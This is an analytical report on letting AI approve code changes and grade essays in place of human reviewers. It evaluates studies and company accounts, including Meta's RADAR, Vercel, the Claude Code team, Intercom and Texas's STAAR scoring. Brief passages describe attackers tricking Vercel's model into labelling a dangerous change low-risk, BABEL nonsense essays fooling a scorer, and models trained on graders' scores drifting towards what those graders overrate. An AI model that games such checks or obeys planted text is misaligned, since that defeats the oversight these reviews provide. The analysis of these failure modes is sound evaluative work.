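| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

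Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI tools can't effectively replace human reviewers. The 23-point difference is statistically significant, but they acknowledge that this correlation doesn't show that AI review caused the difference.

The most likely problem is that maintainers choose which requests to review. They comment on requests that look useful and often merge them, but ignore those that look hopeless, leaving the AI's comment as the only one. Requests with only an AI comment would then be merged less often even if the AI's comments had no effect.

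The automated reviewers in the study also never approved or rejected anything. Someone with authority over the project still decided whether to merge, either directly or through a rule they had set. So the study doesn't compare human acceptance with AI acceptance.

A lower merge rate isn't necessarily a bad result. For example, a maintainer may close a request because an AI reviewer found a serious bug in it. To learn which reviewers make better decisions, researchers would need to assign similar requests to them at random and count the defects in what they accept.

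To explain the lower merge rate, Chowdhury and colleagues looked at the 98 requests that had only automated comments and closed without merging. They searched the comments for words about serious matters such as crashes, security and performance. In 60% of the requests, at most 30% of the comments contained such words, which they take as evidence that useless comments contributed to the failures. But they didn't run the same analysis on the merged requests, so the comments there may have been just as poor. The automated reviewers also included security scanners, which are a weak guide to what a general AI reviewer can do. GitHub's own scanner commented on 36 of the 98 requests.

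### Judging work that no test can settle

Some work has no tests to pass, and its quality may not become clear for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined one such case, AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

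Researchers at first agreed on which of two proposals was better about 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models were statistically close to chance. On 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. Some evidence suggests that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

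With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction. The human and AI figures also come from different procedures. Each model saw both proposals together, while the human figure combines separate scores that could come from two different people. When the team used only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, human agreement was 83%.

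TASTE measures agreement with experts, so it would count a model's preference for an unpopular proposal as an error even if that proposal would have produced better research. Still, a team that wants an AI to accept proposals on its behalf would need it to share the team's priorities, and these models mostly didn't.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE.

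## What happened when companies let AI approve code changes?

Several companies let AI approve some code changes without a human reviewer, and they report that those changes rarely cause trouble. These reports don't show that AI approves changes as well as people do, because the companies gave AI the safest changes and sent the rest to people. The AI's share would probably have caused less trouble whoever approved it. None of the companies assigned changes to AI or human approval at random, and all of them reported on their own systems.

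### How Meta's RADAR decides

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is the largest of these systems. According to Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, a typical change goes through five stages:

1. Eligibility: RADAR checks who or what wrote the change and which code it touches.
2. Risk score: a machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious failure in a live product.
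3. AI review: a language model reads the code and accepts or rejects the change.
4. Deterministic checks: fixed checks, such as the automatic build and tests, must give acceptable results.
5. Landing: if a bot wrote the change, it lands (Meta's word for merging) after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

The eligibility rules depend on the author of the change. Some bots apply a fixed script, for example to rename a function everywhere. Meta approves such a script once, and the script's changes then skip the AI review. Other bots write code with a language model, following a stored prompt called a runbook. To be eligible, a runbook must have had no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of landed changes over the past 60 days. Meta also limits how many changes a runbook can land in a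 day and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

Runbooks with words such as "test" in their names are also excluded, so that people still oversee changes to the testing system. Many public projects instead merge agents' changes to tests with less review than other changes. Meta isn't entirely consistent, because its AI reviewer treats added tests as safe.

RADAR accepts a change written by a person only if the author has a suitable role and is linked to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when the code fails. It doesn't accept changes to open-source code or to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.

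Meta ranks code changes by risk score and sets a cutoff for which ones RADAR may handle. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify. The cutoff is the safest 20% for most bots and the safest 50% for runbooks with good safety records. Organisations within Meta can set their own cutoffs, and one has effectively switched off the score for bots' changes and relies on the AI review.

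The AI reviewer sorts every part of a change into safe and risky categories. Removing unused code, correcting comments and adding log messages count as safe. Bugs, security holes and large structural changes count as risky, and a single one sends the change to a person. The AI can accept a change only if every part counts as safe and the AI's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

A human author whose change passes can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it at all.

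### What RADAR's figures count

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that developers reverted RADAR's changes at one third of the rate for other changes, and that RADAR's changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. The median time a change spent in review was 35% lower than with human reviewers. (The paper also gives a fall of more than 100% in the time from publishing a change to closing it, which is impossible for a length of time.)

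Both safety rates are shares of the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that didn't land through RADAR. If Meta counted only the reverts and incidents from changes that RADAR landed, it should divide them by the 331,720 landed changes. The revert rate would then be a little over half the revert rate for other changes, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the incident rate for other changes. If Meta also counted changes that people landed after RADAR rejected them, the rates partly reflect human decisions.

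Even one thirty-first would be a striking result if the two groups of changes were otherwise alike.

### How sorting alone produces a good record

As an example of what the risk score can do, Adams and colleagues describe a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose there are 10,000 changes, of which 100 cause incidents:

| | Flagged as risky | Not flagged |
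| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Changes that cause incidents | 60 | 40 |
| Incident rate | 6% | 0.44% |

The flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the others. This gap comes from how the changes were sorted and doesn't depend on who reviews them. If a company let an AI approve the 9,000 unflagged changes and gave the 1,000 flagged ones to people, it could report that AI-approved changes caused incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate for human-approved ones. That would be true even if both the AI and the people approved everything without looking.

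The score probably doesn't explain all of RADAR's result. RADAR usually accepts at most the safest half of changes, not the safest 90%, and the difference in risk between the two halves may be smaller than the gap in this example. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of the score on past changes at Meta. The riskiest half contained 84.6% of the changes that had caused severe incidents, making it about 5.5 times as dangerous as the safer half. The riskiest 10% contained only 27.9% of them, though a language model trained for the task caught about one and a half times as many when it also flagged 10% of changes.

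But the score is only one of RADAR's filters. The eligibility rules remove financial code and runbooks with recent incidents, and the AI reviewer rejects anything that isn't plainly routine. These filters might account for the rest of the gap, or the AI might be catching defects that people would have missed. The published figures can't separate the two explanations, and statistical tests can rule out chance as the cause of the gap but not filtering.

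Other companies can sort changes by risk too. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model at Prime Video that assesses risk using only the changed code, not its author or history. On past production data, the model flagged 79% of the changes that had caused incidents, and 93% of the changes it flagged had caused one.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not a causal estimate", point out that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and describe RADAR's changes as "qualitatively different" from those that people typically review. Meta could run a fairer test by sending human reviewers a random half of the changes that have passed every stage. Serious incidents are rare, so the test would need many changes, but RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day.

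### A footnote and a relaxed threshold

The paper's only direct evidence on human review is in a footnote, which says that experts examined all of the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The researchers probably meant that no reviewer would have caught the faults. Taken literally, the sentence means that no reviewer had caught them, which is to be expected for changes that went on to cause incidents.

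If so, human review wouldn't have prevented these incidents, which counts in RADAR's favour. Faults also tend to seem more obvious once people know about them, so experts looking back would be more likely to overrate human reviewers than underrate them. However, the experts were apparently Meta employees judging their own company's system, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how the experts decided.

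Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that RADAR approved more changes without becoming less safe. They support this with the same two ratios, one third and one fiftieth, calculated over all 535,290 reviewed changes. That conclusion requires separate rates from before and after the threshold moved, because the combined incident rate might still look low even if RADAR's rate had doubled.

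### Vercel's trial

Vercel, which hosts websites, tried a simpler system in 2026. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the company used it on a shared codebase for its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. Every change used to need a person's approval. Vercel found that over half of those approvals had no comments and that 18% were given in under five minutes.

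Vercel now has a language model read the code, title and description of each change and label it high or low risk. Changes to payments, logins, security, stored data and infrastructure are high risk and still need human review. Changes to styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off are low risk, and the system approves them automatically. Changes that alter at least 100 files or touch certain protected files go to a person whatever label the model gives them.

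Vercel introduced the system in three phases. At first the model only labelled changes, then it explained its labels to engineers, and finally it began approving low-risk changes. Vercel had decided in advance to stop the trial if the share of changes that developers reverted rose to three times its usual 1.7%.

In Vercel's trial, the model judges whether a code change is risky, not whether it is correct. It can return only two answers, and "low risk" leads straight to approval. The trial therefore mostly tests whether low-risk changes need a reviewer at all, and provides little evidence about how well an AI would review them.

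Engineers merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none of them. They reverted 2 of the 513 that got a review (0.39%). Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

The engineers chose which changes to send for review, however. Someone who is unsure about a change is more likely to ask a colleague to look at it, so the reviewed changes may have been the more doubtful ones. Review might have prevented faults in that group and still left it with more reverts than the other group. The reviews may also have been superficial, since 70% of them produced no comments.

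Two reverts are too few to compare the groups. If both reverts had fallen at random among the 1,184 low-risk changes, they would both have been in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

Low-risk changes as a whole had a revert rate of about 0.2%, roughly a tenth of the 1.7% that Vercel recorded for all changes before the trial. That ratio is far lower than RADAR's one third, even though a simple sorting step picked out these changes with no AI check of correctness.

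### What zero failures can rule out

A run of 671 changes without a revert doesn't mean that the risk is zero. Vercel gives an upper limit of 0.6%, using a standard method for proportions called the Wilson interval. The method keeps every possible revert rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. For n changes the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The observed rate is zero, so the highest rate that the method keeps satisfies

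p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

With n = 671, this is 3.84 / 674.84, or about 0.57%. Vercel's result is therefore compatible with a true revert rate of one change in 200.

Whether 0.57% is low enough depends on how much harm a bad change can do. One bad change in 200 would be a disaster if it exposed a customer database, but only a nuisance if it got a page colour wrong. The limit also applies only to changes like those in the trial, so it would no longer hold if Vercel relaxed its definition of low risk or if engineers started to skip review on changes they were less sure of.

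### The risky change that a person approved

During Vercel's trial, one change to how its site redirects visitors caused an incident, and the company had to restore an earlier version of the site. The model had labelled the change high risk, and a person then reviewed, approved and merged it.

Vercel presents this as a case where the AI caught a dangerous change and the human let it through. That is partly fair, but the model only had to decide whether a person should review the change, not find the fault. The reviewer knew the change was risky but may not have known what was wrong with it. The case still shows that sending a change to a person doesn't make it safe.

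Human review of high-risk changes seems to have improved in some ways. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 changes a week to about five, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from almost 25 hours to 9. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27% of high-risk changes, up from 6%. Some of that increase may have come from reviewers seeing the high-risk label and expecting a problem. People still approved 11.9% of high-risk changes with hardly any scrutiny, compared with 12.4% before.

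Automatic approval also lets attackers get a dangerous change merged if they can make the model label it as low risk. Vercel strips invisible characters from the text the model reads and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. It says a successful attack would at worst get one low-risk change approved. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would try to pass off a high-risk change as a low-risk one. The rule about protected files limits the damage only for the files it covers.

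### The Claude Code team's layers

The team that builds Claude Code lets AI check everything and varies the number of people. In Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team says Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. A typical change goes through these checks:

- Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the code in a fresh context.
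- Once the request is open, several agents look for bugs, others vote on each suspected bug, and a separate review covers security. Unresolved findings block the merge.
- A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from no people, one person or two.
- The system repeats the automatic checks on the latest version of the shared code before merging.
- Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and customers then get it in stages. If something breaks, the team can switch the feature off or revert the change.

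The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, so many changes could merge without anyone else having looked at them.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, describes further rules from the team's account. Changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control testing always need a person, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team also turns every past incident into a test case for its AI reviewer, and drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't improve its score. This is a useful practice, because it measures the reviewer on faults that mattered.

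AI reviewers can also waste effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. The AI now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

### A lower share of reverts can still mean more reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of changes that the Claude Code team merged more than doubled, while the share that it had to revert fell by more than 40%. Both figures sound good, but the total number of reverts depends on the two together. With an exact doubling and an exact fall of 40%, the total changes by a factor of

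2 × 0.6 = 1.2

If the team had merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, it would have had 50 reverts. If it then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, it would have had 60, an increase of 20%. With twice as many merges, the revert rate would have to halve to keep the total level. The team says only "more than" for both the increase in merges and the drop in the revert rate, so the actual total could have risen or fallen.

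Twenty percent more reverts may be a good trade for twice as much finished work if each revert causes little disruption. The team has worked to make mistakes quick to undo, which supports that view. But users are affected by the total number of failures rather than the share of changes that fail.

The fall of 40% is also hard to attribute to the review process. The team had no comparison group, and the model writing the code may have improved over the four months. The team published its account on 15 October, so September's changes had less time to go wrong than earlier ones. Developers can take much longer than a few weeks to revert a change. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018), a study of the Linux operating system from before coding agents, found that one group of reverted changes had lasted a median of 250 days.

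### Every reviewer is Claude

The programmer paddo admires the process but objects that the same model does all the AI reviewing. Reviewers that share a model tend to share blind spots, so several votes from Claude may be little more reliable than one.

paddo searched five weeks of logs and found 51 cases where another company's model had reviewed a change after Claude. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real when it checked, and in 29 it found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

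According to paddo, these counts are rough. The 29 reviews cover only about ten changes, and 12 of the reviews are of the same pull request. Some of the bugs were in code the author added after Claude's review. More importantly, paddo gives no matching count for a second review by Claude, which might also have found new bugs. The logs are therefore stronger evidence for a second review than for using a different model to do it.

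Anthropic has begun to sell AI approval of code changes. When it launched its Code Review product earlier in 2026, Anthropic said approving a change was "still a human call". By November, Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* offered customers a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a codebase, and where Claude may approve them. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic also released a test version of a new set of review agents that month. Other teams can therefore adopt AI approval without building a system like Meta's, but they may not have Meta's testing or staged releases as safeguards.

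### Intercom's tenfold difference

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, says AI approves over 19% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a reviewer made of several agents. One checks whether the code matches its description, another looks for logical errors and another looks for safety problems. In a trial on old changes, the reviewer flagged a one-line edit to on-screen text. Engineers assumed the reviewer was wrong, then found that the new wording contradicted a rule elsewhere in the program.

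Intercom began with a pilot of over 100 changes and reverted none of those that the AI approved. By the formula above, 100 changes without a revert are compatible with a true revert rate of up to 3.7%. In the first four weeks after the pilot, another 497 changes went from writing to release without human involvement, but Intercom doesn't say how many of them it reverted.

It does give revert rates for code by different authors:

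| | Written by AI | Written by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backend (servers and data) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (what users see) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

The table compares revert rates by who wrote the code, not who approved it, yet Intercom treats this tenfold difference as evidence that its AI approves changes at least as well as people do. Agents are involved in over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, while AI approves about 19%. If those shares also held when the company measured the revert rates, people approved roughly four in five of the agents' changes, and the low rates for AI-written code are due more to human approval than to AI approval.

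The few changes that people still write themselves may also be the difficult ones. Linux had a similar gap long before coding agents existed. Its developers reverted 2.81% of hand-made changes but only about 0.3% of those made with the help of software tools, probably in part because these tools suit simple, repetitive fixes.

Intercom also points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage. This shows that human review isn't perfect, but not that it's worse than AI review, because people also approved nearly all the harmless changes.

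### Smaller reports and a less orderly case

Two other companies report no failures. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes 500 AI-approved changes at Customer.io, a marketing software company, with no production incidents. The formula gives an upper limit of about 0.8% for the incident rate. North's *Review is the bottleneck now* (2026) reports no reverts or incidents from AI approvals at Rewind, a data backup company, after one week of trial verdicts and one week of real use. About 40% of changes there qualified for AI approval, and many of those were one-line edits to adopt a new version of an internal library.

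North adds that when a person also reviewed a change the AI had approved, the two agreed about 99% of the time. Agreement would also be high if reviewers approved almost everything, and a reviewer who approved changes without reading them would agree every time.

The companies disagree about what makes a change risky. Intercom's AI does not approve large changes. North argues that size is a poor guide to risk because a twelve-line change to a big database table can take down the whole service, while 3,000 lines of automatically generated code may be harmless. Rewind therefore grades changes by what its reviewers find in them, and uses size only to exclude changes too large for anyone to review properly. North's argument is persuasive about small changes.

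Results look much worse where human review lapsed without a plan. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that measures software teams. As their teams moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request more than tripled and merges without any review rose by 31%. Reviews lapsed because reviewers couldn't keep up, whereas Meta and Vercel had chosen which changes could go without a reviewer. The amount of code, the way people wrote it and the amount of review all changed at once, so the missing reviews may have caused only a small part of the rise in incidents.

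### Errors that nobody reverts

Reverts and incidents are the main measures of safety in all of these accounts, and both miss most ordinary bugs. In *RippleGUItester*, Su, Pradel and Chen (2026) traced 97,347 changes merged into the Firefox browser between 2019 and the start of 2025. At least 11,910 (12.2%) introduced a new bug, despite tests and code review. The true share is higher, because some bugs remain undiscovered and developers don't always trace a bug to the change that caused it.

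The 12.2% figure for Firefox is about seven times Vercel's usual revert rate of 1.7%, though Firefox is a different kind of program from Vercel's websites. Developers often fix a bug with another change instead of reverting the original, which likely explains much of the gap. A team's revert rate could therefore fall while its number of bugs grows.

Many of the Firefox bugs appeared only in unusual circumstances. One change corrected the address of the page that lists saved passwords. The page opened properly from the main menu, but when someone opened it from a pop-up window, it now appeared inside the pop-up. Su and colleagues built an AI system that operates a program's windows and buttons before and after a change and compares the results. It found 26 unreported bugs in the latest versions of Firefox and three other programs. Developers later said two of them were intended behaviour.

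### Slow decay

Some harm is too gradual to cause an incident. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used code-scanning tools to track 464,900 problems that AI-written changes had introduced into public projects. At the latest count, 22.7% were still there, some after more than nine months. AI removed slightly more untidy code than it added, but it introduced more security problems and correctness errors than it fixed. Scanners raise false alarms, so some of these problems will never cause harm.

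Such problems can slow down later work. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites a study of 807 public projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. The projects sped up for a while, but their code became more complex and set off more warnings, which eventually slowed them down. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four models on tasks that built on earlier changes. The models more often did worse when building on an agent's change than on a person's. Standard measures of code quality didn't explain the difference well. The clearest sign in the code was that agents' changes had subtly altered the program's behavior, the kind of fault that passes tests and never leads to a revert.

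Researchers don't yet agree on how well agents' code lasts. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that the answer depends on how they measure it. Some studies follow code for a few days and others for months, and some compare agents with people in the same project while others pool many projects. One study found that people's changes kept all their added lines slightly more often than any agent's did. The companies' own accounts are even weaker evidence, since Rewind's covers two weeks and the Claude Code team's covers four months.

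### Correct work that nobody wanted

A change can also work and still be one the team shouldn't accept. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 agent-written requests that public projects had rejected. Only 126 (35.7%) showed a visible failure by the agent. Another 110 were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, and the researchers couldn't find a reason for the remaining 117. Some of those 117 may have contained faults that the maintainers never mentioned. Even so, people evidently reject many agent-written changes for reasons other than bugs.

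An AI that accepts such a change won't cause an incident, and developers may have no reason to revert it. The team has one more feature to maintain, but counting incidents and reverts wouldn't capture that extra work.

A person would probably review the billing change from earlier under several of these systems. Vercel's model treats payments as high risk, the Claude Code team always requires a person for billing, and Meta excludes code that affects financial reporting. But these rules depend on the subject of a change, not on whether the request was right. If the manager had made the same mistake in a page describing the discount, Vercel's model could have labelled it a harmless text change. Customers would then read that the installation fee was discounted too, and nobody would revert the page until a customer complained about an invoice.

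## What does automated grading show about removing the human marker?

Automated graders agree with human markers well on ordinary answers but much less on unusual ones. The standard measure of agreement barely reflects this difference. Most testing programmes have therefore kept some people in the process. The weakness on unusual answers matters more when the grader's scores are used to train another AI, because training pushes that model towards whatever the grader overrates.

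Grading produces a mark, and if the mark is wrong, somebody has to reread the essay to discover the mistake, whereas a bad code change may later crash a program. Testing companies have used machines to score essays since the late 1990s, so automated grading has a longer record than automated approval of code.

### Three ways to divide the marking

In the first design, a machine checks a person's score. ETS, which runs the GRE, a test for admission to graduate schools, received more than 1.3 million GRE essays in 2012. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe how ETS can use its scoring program, e-rater, as this check. One person and e-rater each score the essay. If the scores are close, the human score stands. If they differ too much, a second person scores the essay and ETS averages the two human scores.

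The machine's score is used only to determine whether another person reads the essay. On an older version of the GRE, e-rater and people gave notably different average scores to essays from some demographic groups, and this check design kept those differences from harming anyone's score. It can't catch a mistake that the person and the machine both make.

In the second design, the machine gives the score and people read a sample. Massachusetts does this in grades 3–8, where a machine gives essays their first score and people check 10% of them, according to the state education department's page *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from a machine and one from a person.

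In the third, the machine scores alone. A New Jersey official said that machines alone had scored about 90% of the essays on the state's tests the previous year, according to the newsletter of ClassCloud, an education technology vendor.

For most students, the second design is the same as the third, since nobody reads their essay. *The Quest for Consistency*, a paper from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, objects to this as unfair. If two people score only some answers and a supervisor settles their disagreements, the students who wrote them get a more robust process than the rest.

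### How Texas chooses which answers a person reads

Texas redesigned its state tests, STAAR, in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written answers. Officials estimated that scoring them all by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15–20 million a year, as News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports. Since December 2023, the state has instead used a hybrid system, in which a scoring engine learns from answers that people have already scored, using features such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and some related to meaning.

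Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains what happens to each answer on the reading and writing tests:

1. Fixed rules give zero to some answers, such as blank ones, essays of fewer than nine words and essays mostly copied from the test. Nobody reads these.
2. The system sends about 10% of the remaining answers to people at random.
3. It sends answers with strange vocabulary or odd combinations of scores to expert scorers.
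4. It also sends people the answers on which the engine's confidence is in the lowest tenth.

When a person scores an answer, that score is final. The person doesn't see the engine's score, which removes one source of automation bias.

In spring 2024 the system handled 9,690,388 answers. The engine alone settled 71.8% of them and people scored 28.2%. Low confidence accounted for about 16% of all answers, the random sample for 10% and odd answers for 2%. (The first figure exceeds a tenth because two versions of the engine each flagged their own least confident answers.)

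Sources disagree about how many scoring jobs automated grading replaced, but their figures imply a cut of about two-thirds. The Texas Tribune (2024) quotes an official who said the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle reports a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000, for a net saving of about $9.8 million.

The automatic zeros get little attention, although they made up about a tenth of all essays. Most are surely right, since an eight-word essay has little to score. But the random sample leaves them out, so if the copying rule wrongly gave a zero to a student who quoted a lot, the agreement figures wouldn't show it.

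During each round of tests, the contractor also retrains the engine on the scores that people gave to the random sample, then uses the new version to rescore everything. A state that dismissed all its scorers would lose this training data as well as the check on the engine's scores.

### How a good agreement score hides bad marks

Testing companies usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. It counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap:

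κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same essay. The chance disagreement is what that average would be if somebody shuffled one marker's scores among the essays at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling. Texas requires a kappa of at least 0.70 for its essay scores.

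Suppose a person and a machine each score 1,000 essays on a scale of 1 to 5. Of these, 980 are ordinary, and both markers spread them evenly over the five scores. The other 20 are excellent but unusual, perhaps because the students wrote them as dialogues. The person gives each a 5, and the machine gives each a 1.

| | Ordinary essays | Unusual essays | All essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
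| Same score | 780 | 0 | 780 |
| One point apart | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Four points apart | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Sum of squared differences | 200 | 320 | 520 |

The observed disagreement is 520 / 1,000 = 0.52. With these scores, the chance disagreement is about 4.08, so

κ = 1 − 0.52 / 4.08 ≈ 0.87

The machine's overall kappa of 0.87 is well above the 0.70 standard, and its scores are within one point of the person's on 98% of essays. Yet it made the largest possible error on all 20 unusual essays, and kappa for those essays alone is 0. Overall kappa would have been 0.95 if the machine had scored them correctly, but nobody who saw only the 0.87 would guess what had happened.

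Texas's figures have a milder version of this pattern. For short answers, they show how often two markers gave exactly the same score:

| | Two people | A person and the engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

In the random sample, the engine agreed with human markers slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but on low-confidence answers it agreed with them less often than a second human marker did. For essays, kappa between the engine and human markers ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 in the random sample and from 0.38 to 0.76 on low-confidence essays. Part of that drop is probably statistical, because low-confidence essays tend to have a narrower range of scores, which lowers kappa even when errors are no larger. But exact agreement also fell, from 49–61% to 27–50%.

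Texas has people score those low-confidence answers, so the engine's worst scores don't count. This works only if the engine's confidence is low when its score is wrong. If it gives a strange essay the wrong score with high confidence, a person will probably see that essay only if it is in the random sample.

People can also produce strange essays deliberately. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, worked with students to build BABEL, a program that generates grammatical nonsense from up to three keywords. A commercial scoring product gave a BABEL essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6. A person would have noticed within a paragraph that the essay was meaningless, but the product rewarded long words and complex sentences, which usually accompany good writing but can also appear in nonsense.

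### Human markers disagree too

In Texas, two trained scorers gave an essay the same score 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the question and on whether they were scoring ideas or use of language. This is modest agreement for scales with only three or four possible scores. Agreement fell to between 48% and 63% on the low-confidence essays, so sending a difficult essay to a person doesn't guarantee a reliable mark.

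The engine combines two models for each essay. In the random sample, one of them agreed with the human scorer more often than a second human did on all 16 comparisons, by between 0.6 and 7.5 percentage points. Its developers had trained it to predict human scores, partly on answers from that same sample, so the comparison slightly overstates how well it agrees with human scorers. Still, the result is reasonable evidence that the engine is about as consistent with a human scorer on typical essays as another human would be.

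These disagreements make the results of re-marking hard to interpret. When the Dallas school district asked for thousands of tests to be scored again, about a third received higher scores. A second human reader would have changed many of the scores even if a person had given the first ones, and increases would be more likely still if Dallas chose answers that looked underrated. To learn whether the engine was at fault, the state would need readers to re-mark a random set of answers, some first scored by people and some by the engine, without knowing which were which.

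Texas also compared results for girls, boys, Black students, Latino students, white students, poorer students and students learning English. For essays and one-point answers, the engine met the state's standards for every group. It fell short on one of the eight two-point questions for boys and on one for students learning English. The average gap between human and machine essay scores was at most 0.04 standard deviations in every group. This is good evidence against a large bias relative to human scorers, but if those scorers were unfair to a group, an engine that copied them would pass the same test.

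Human and machine errors also spread differently. Human markers vary in severity, and ETS notes that their mistakes can add systematic bias to scores. But each person marks only some of the answers, while a fault in one engine affects every similar answer in the state.

### The essays that Massachusetts scored wrongly

In 2025, a temporary technical fault caused a machine to misscore about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (0.19%) in the Massachusetts state tests. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), from the news site Boston.com, reports that the errors affected 145 districts. The state described this as an average of one or two students per district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts averages nearly ten essays each.

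A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July while looking at preliminary results. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, a senior official in the district, then reread three essays. The scores on two of them were off by one and two points. The third had received 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it 6. The state's contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays, examined random batches of others and resolved the problem by early August.

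The state gives districts time each year to report discrepancies, and in that sense the system worked. But the 10% human check should also have included some of the faulty essays. If it covered them at the normal rate, people would have read about 140 of them among roughly 75,000 checked essays. Markers would ordinarily have disagreed on thousands of the checked essays, so a check of overall agreement alone could easily have missed the fault. A rule that flagged every gap of five or six points would have been more likely to catch it.

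A teacher who has read a child's writing all year can tell that a zero is implausible without knowing anything about the scoring engine. The sample readers lacked this advantage. The same kind of outside knowledge lets a colleague catch the mistake in the billing example.

### Why England doesn't allow AI as the only marker

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Its rules require human judgement in marking, and it fears that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair (Ofqual, 2024). Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition behind the requirement for human judgement, which says that an assessor is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

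The rule concerns judgement, so Ofqual's 2024 policy doesn't count a program as AI if human experts set its marking rules and it can't depart from them. The Texas system would still break the rule because no person judges most of the answers.

Ofqual hasn't changed its position since. Its *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) calls AI promising for checking human markers and training new ones but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, and BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* repeats Ofqual's statement that "our regulatory approach remains the same".

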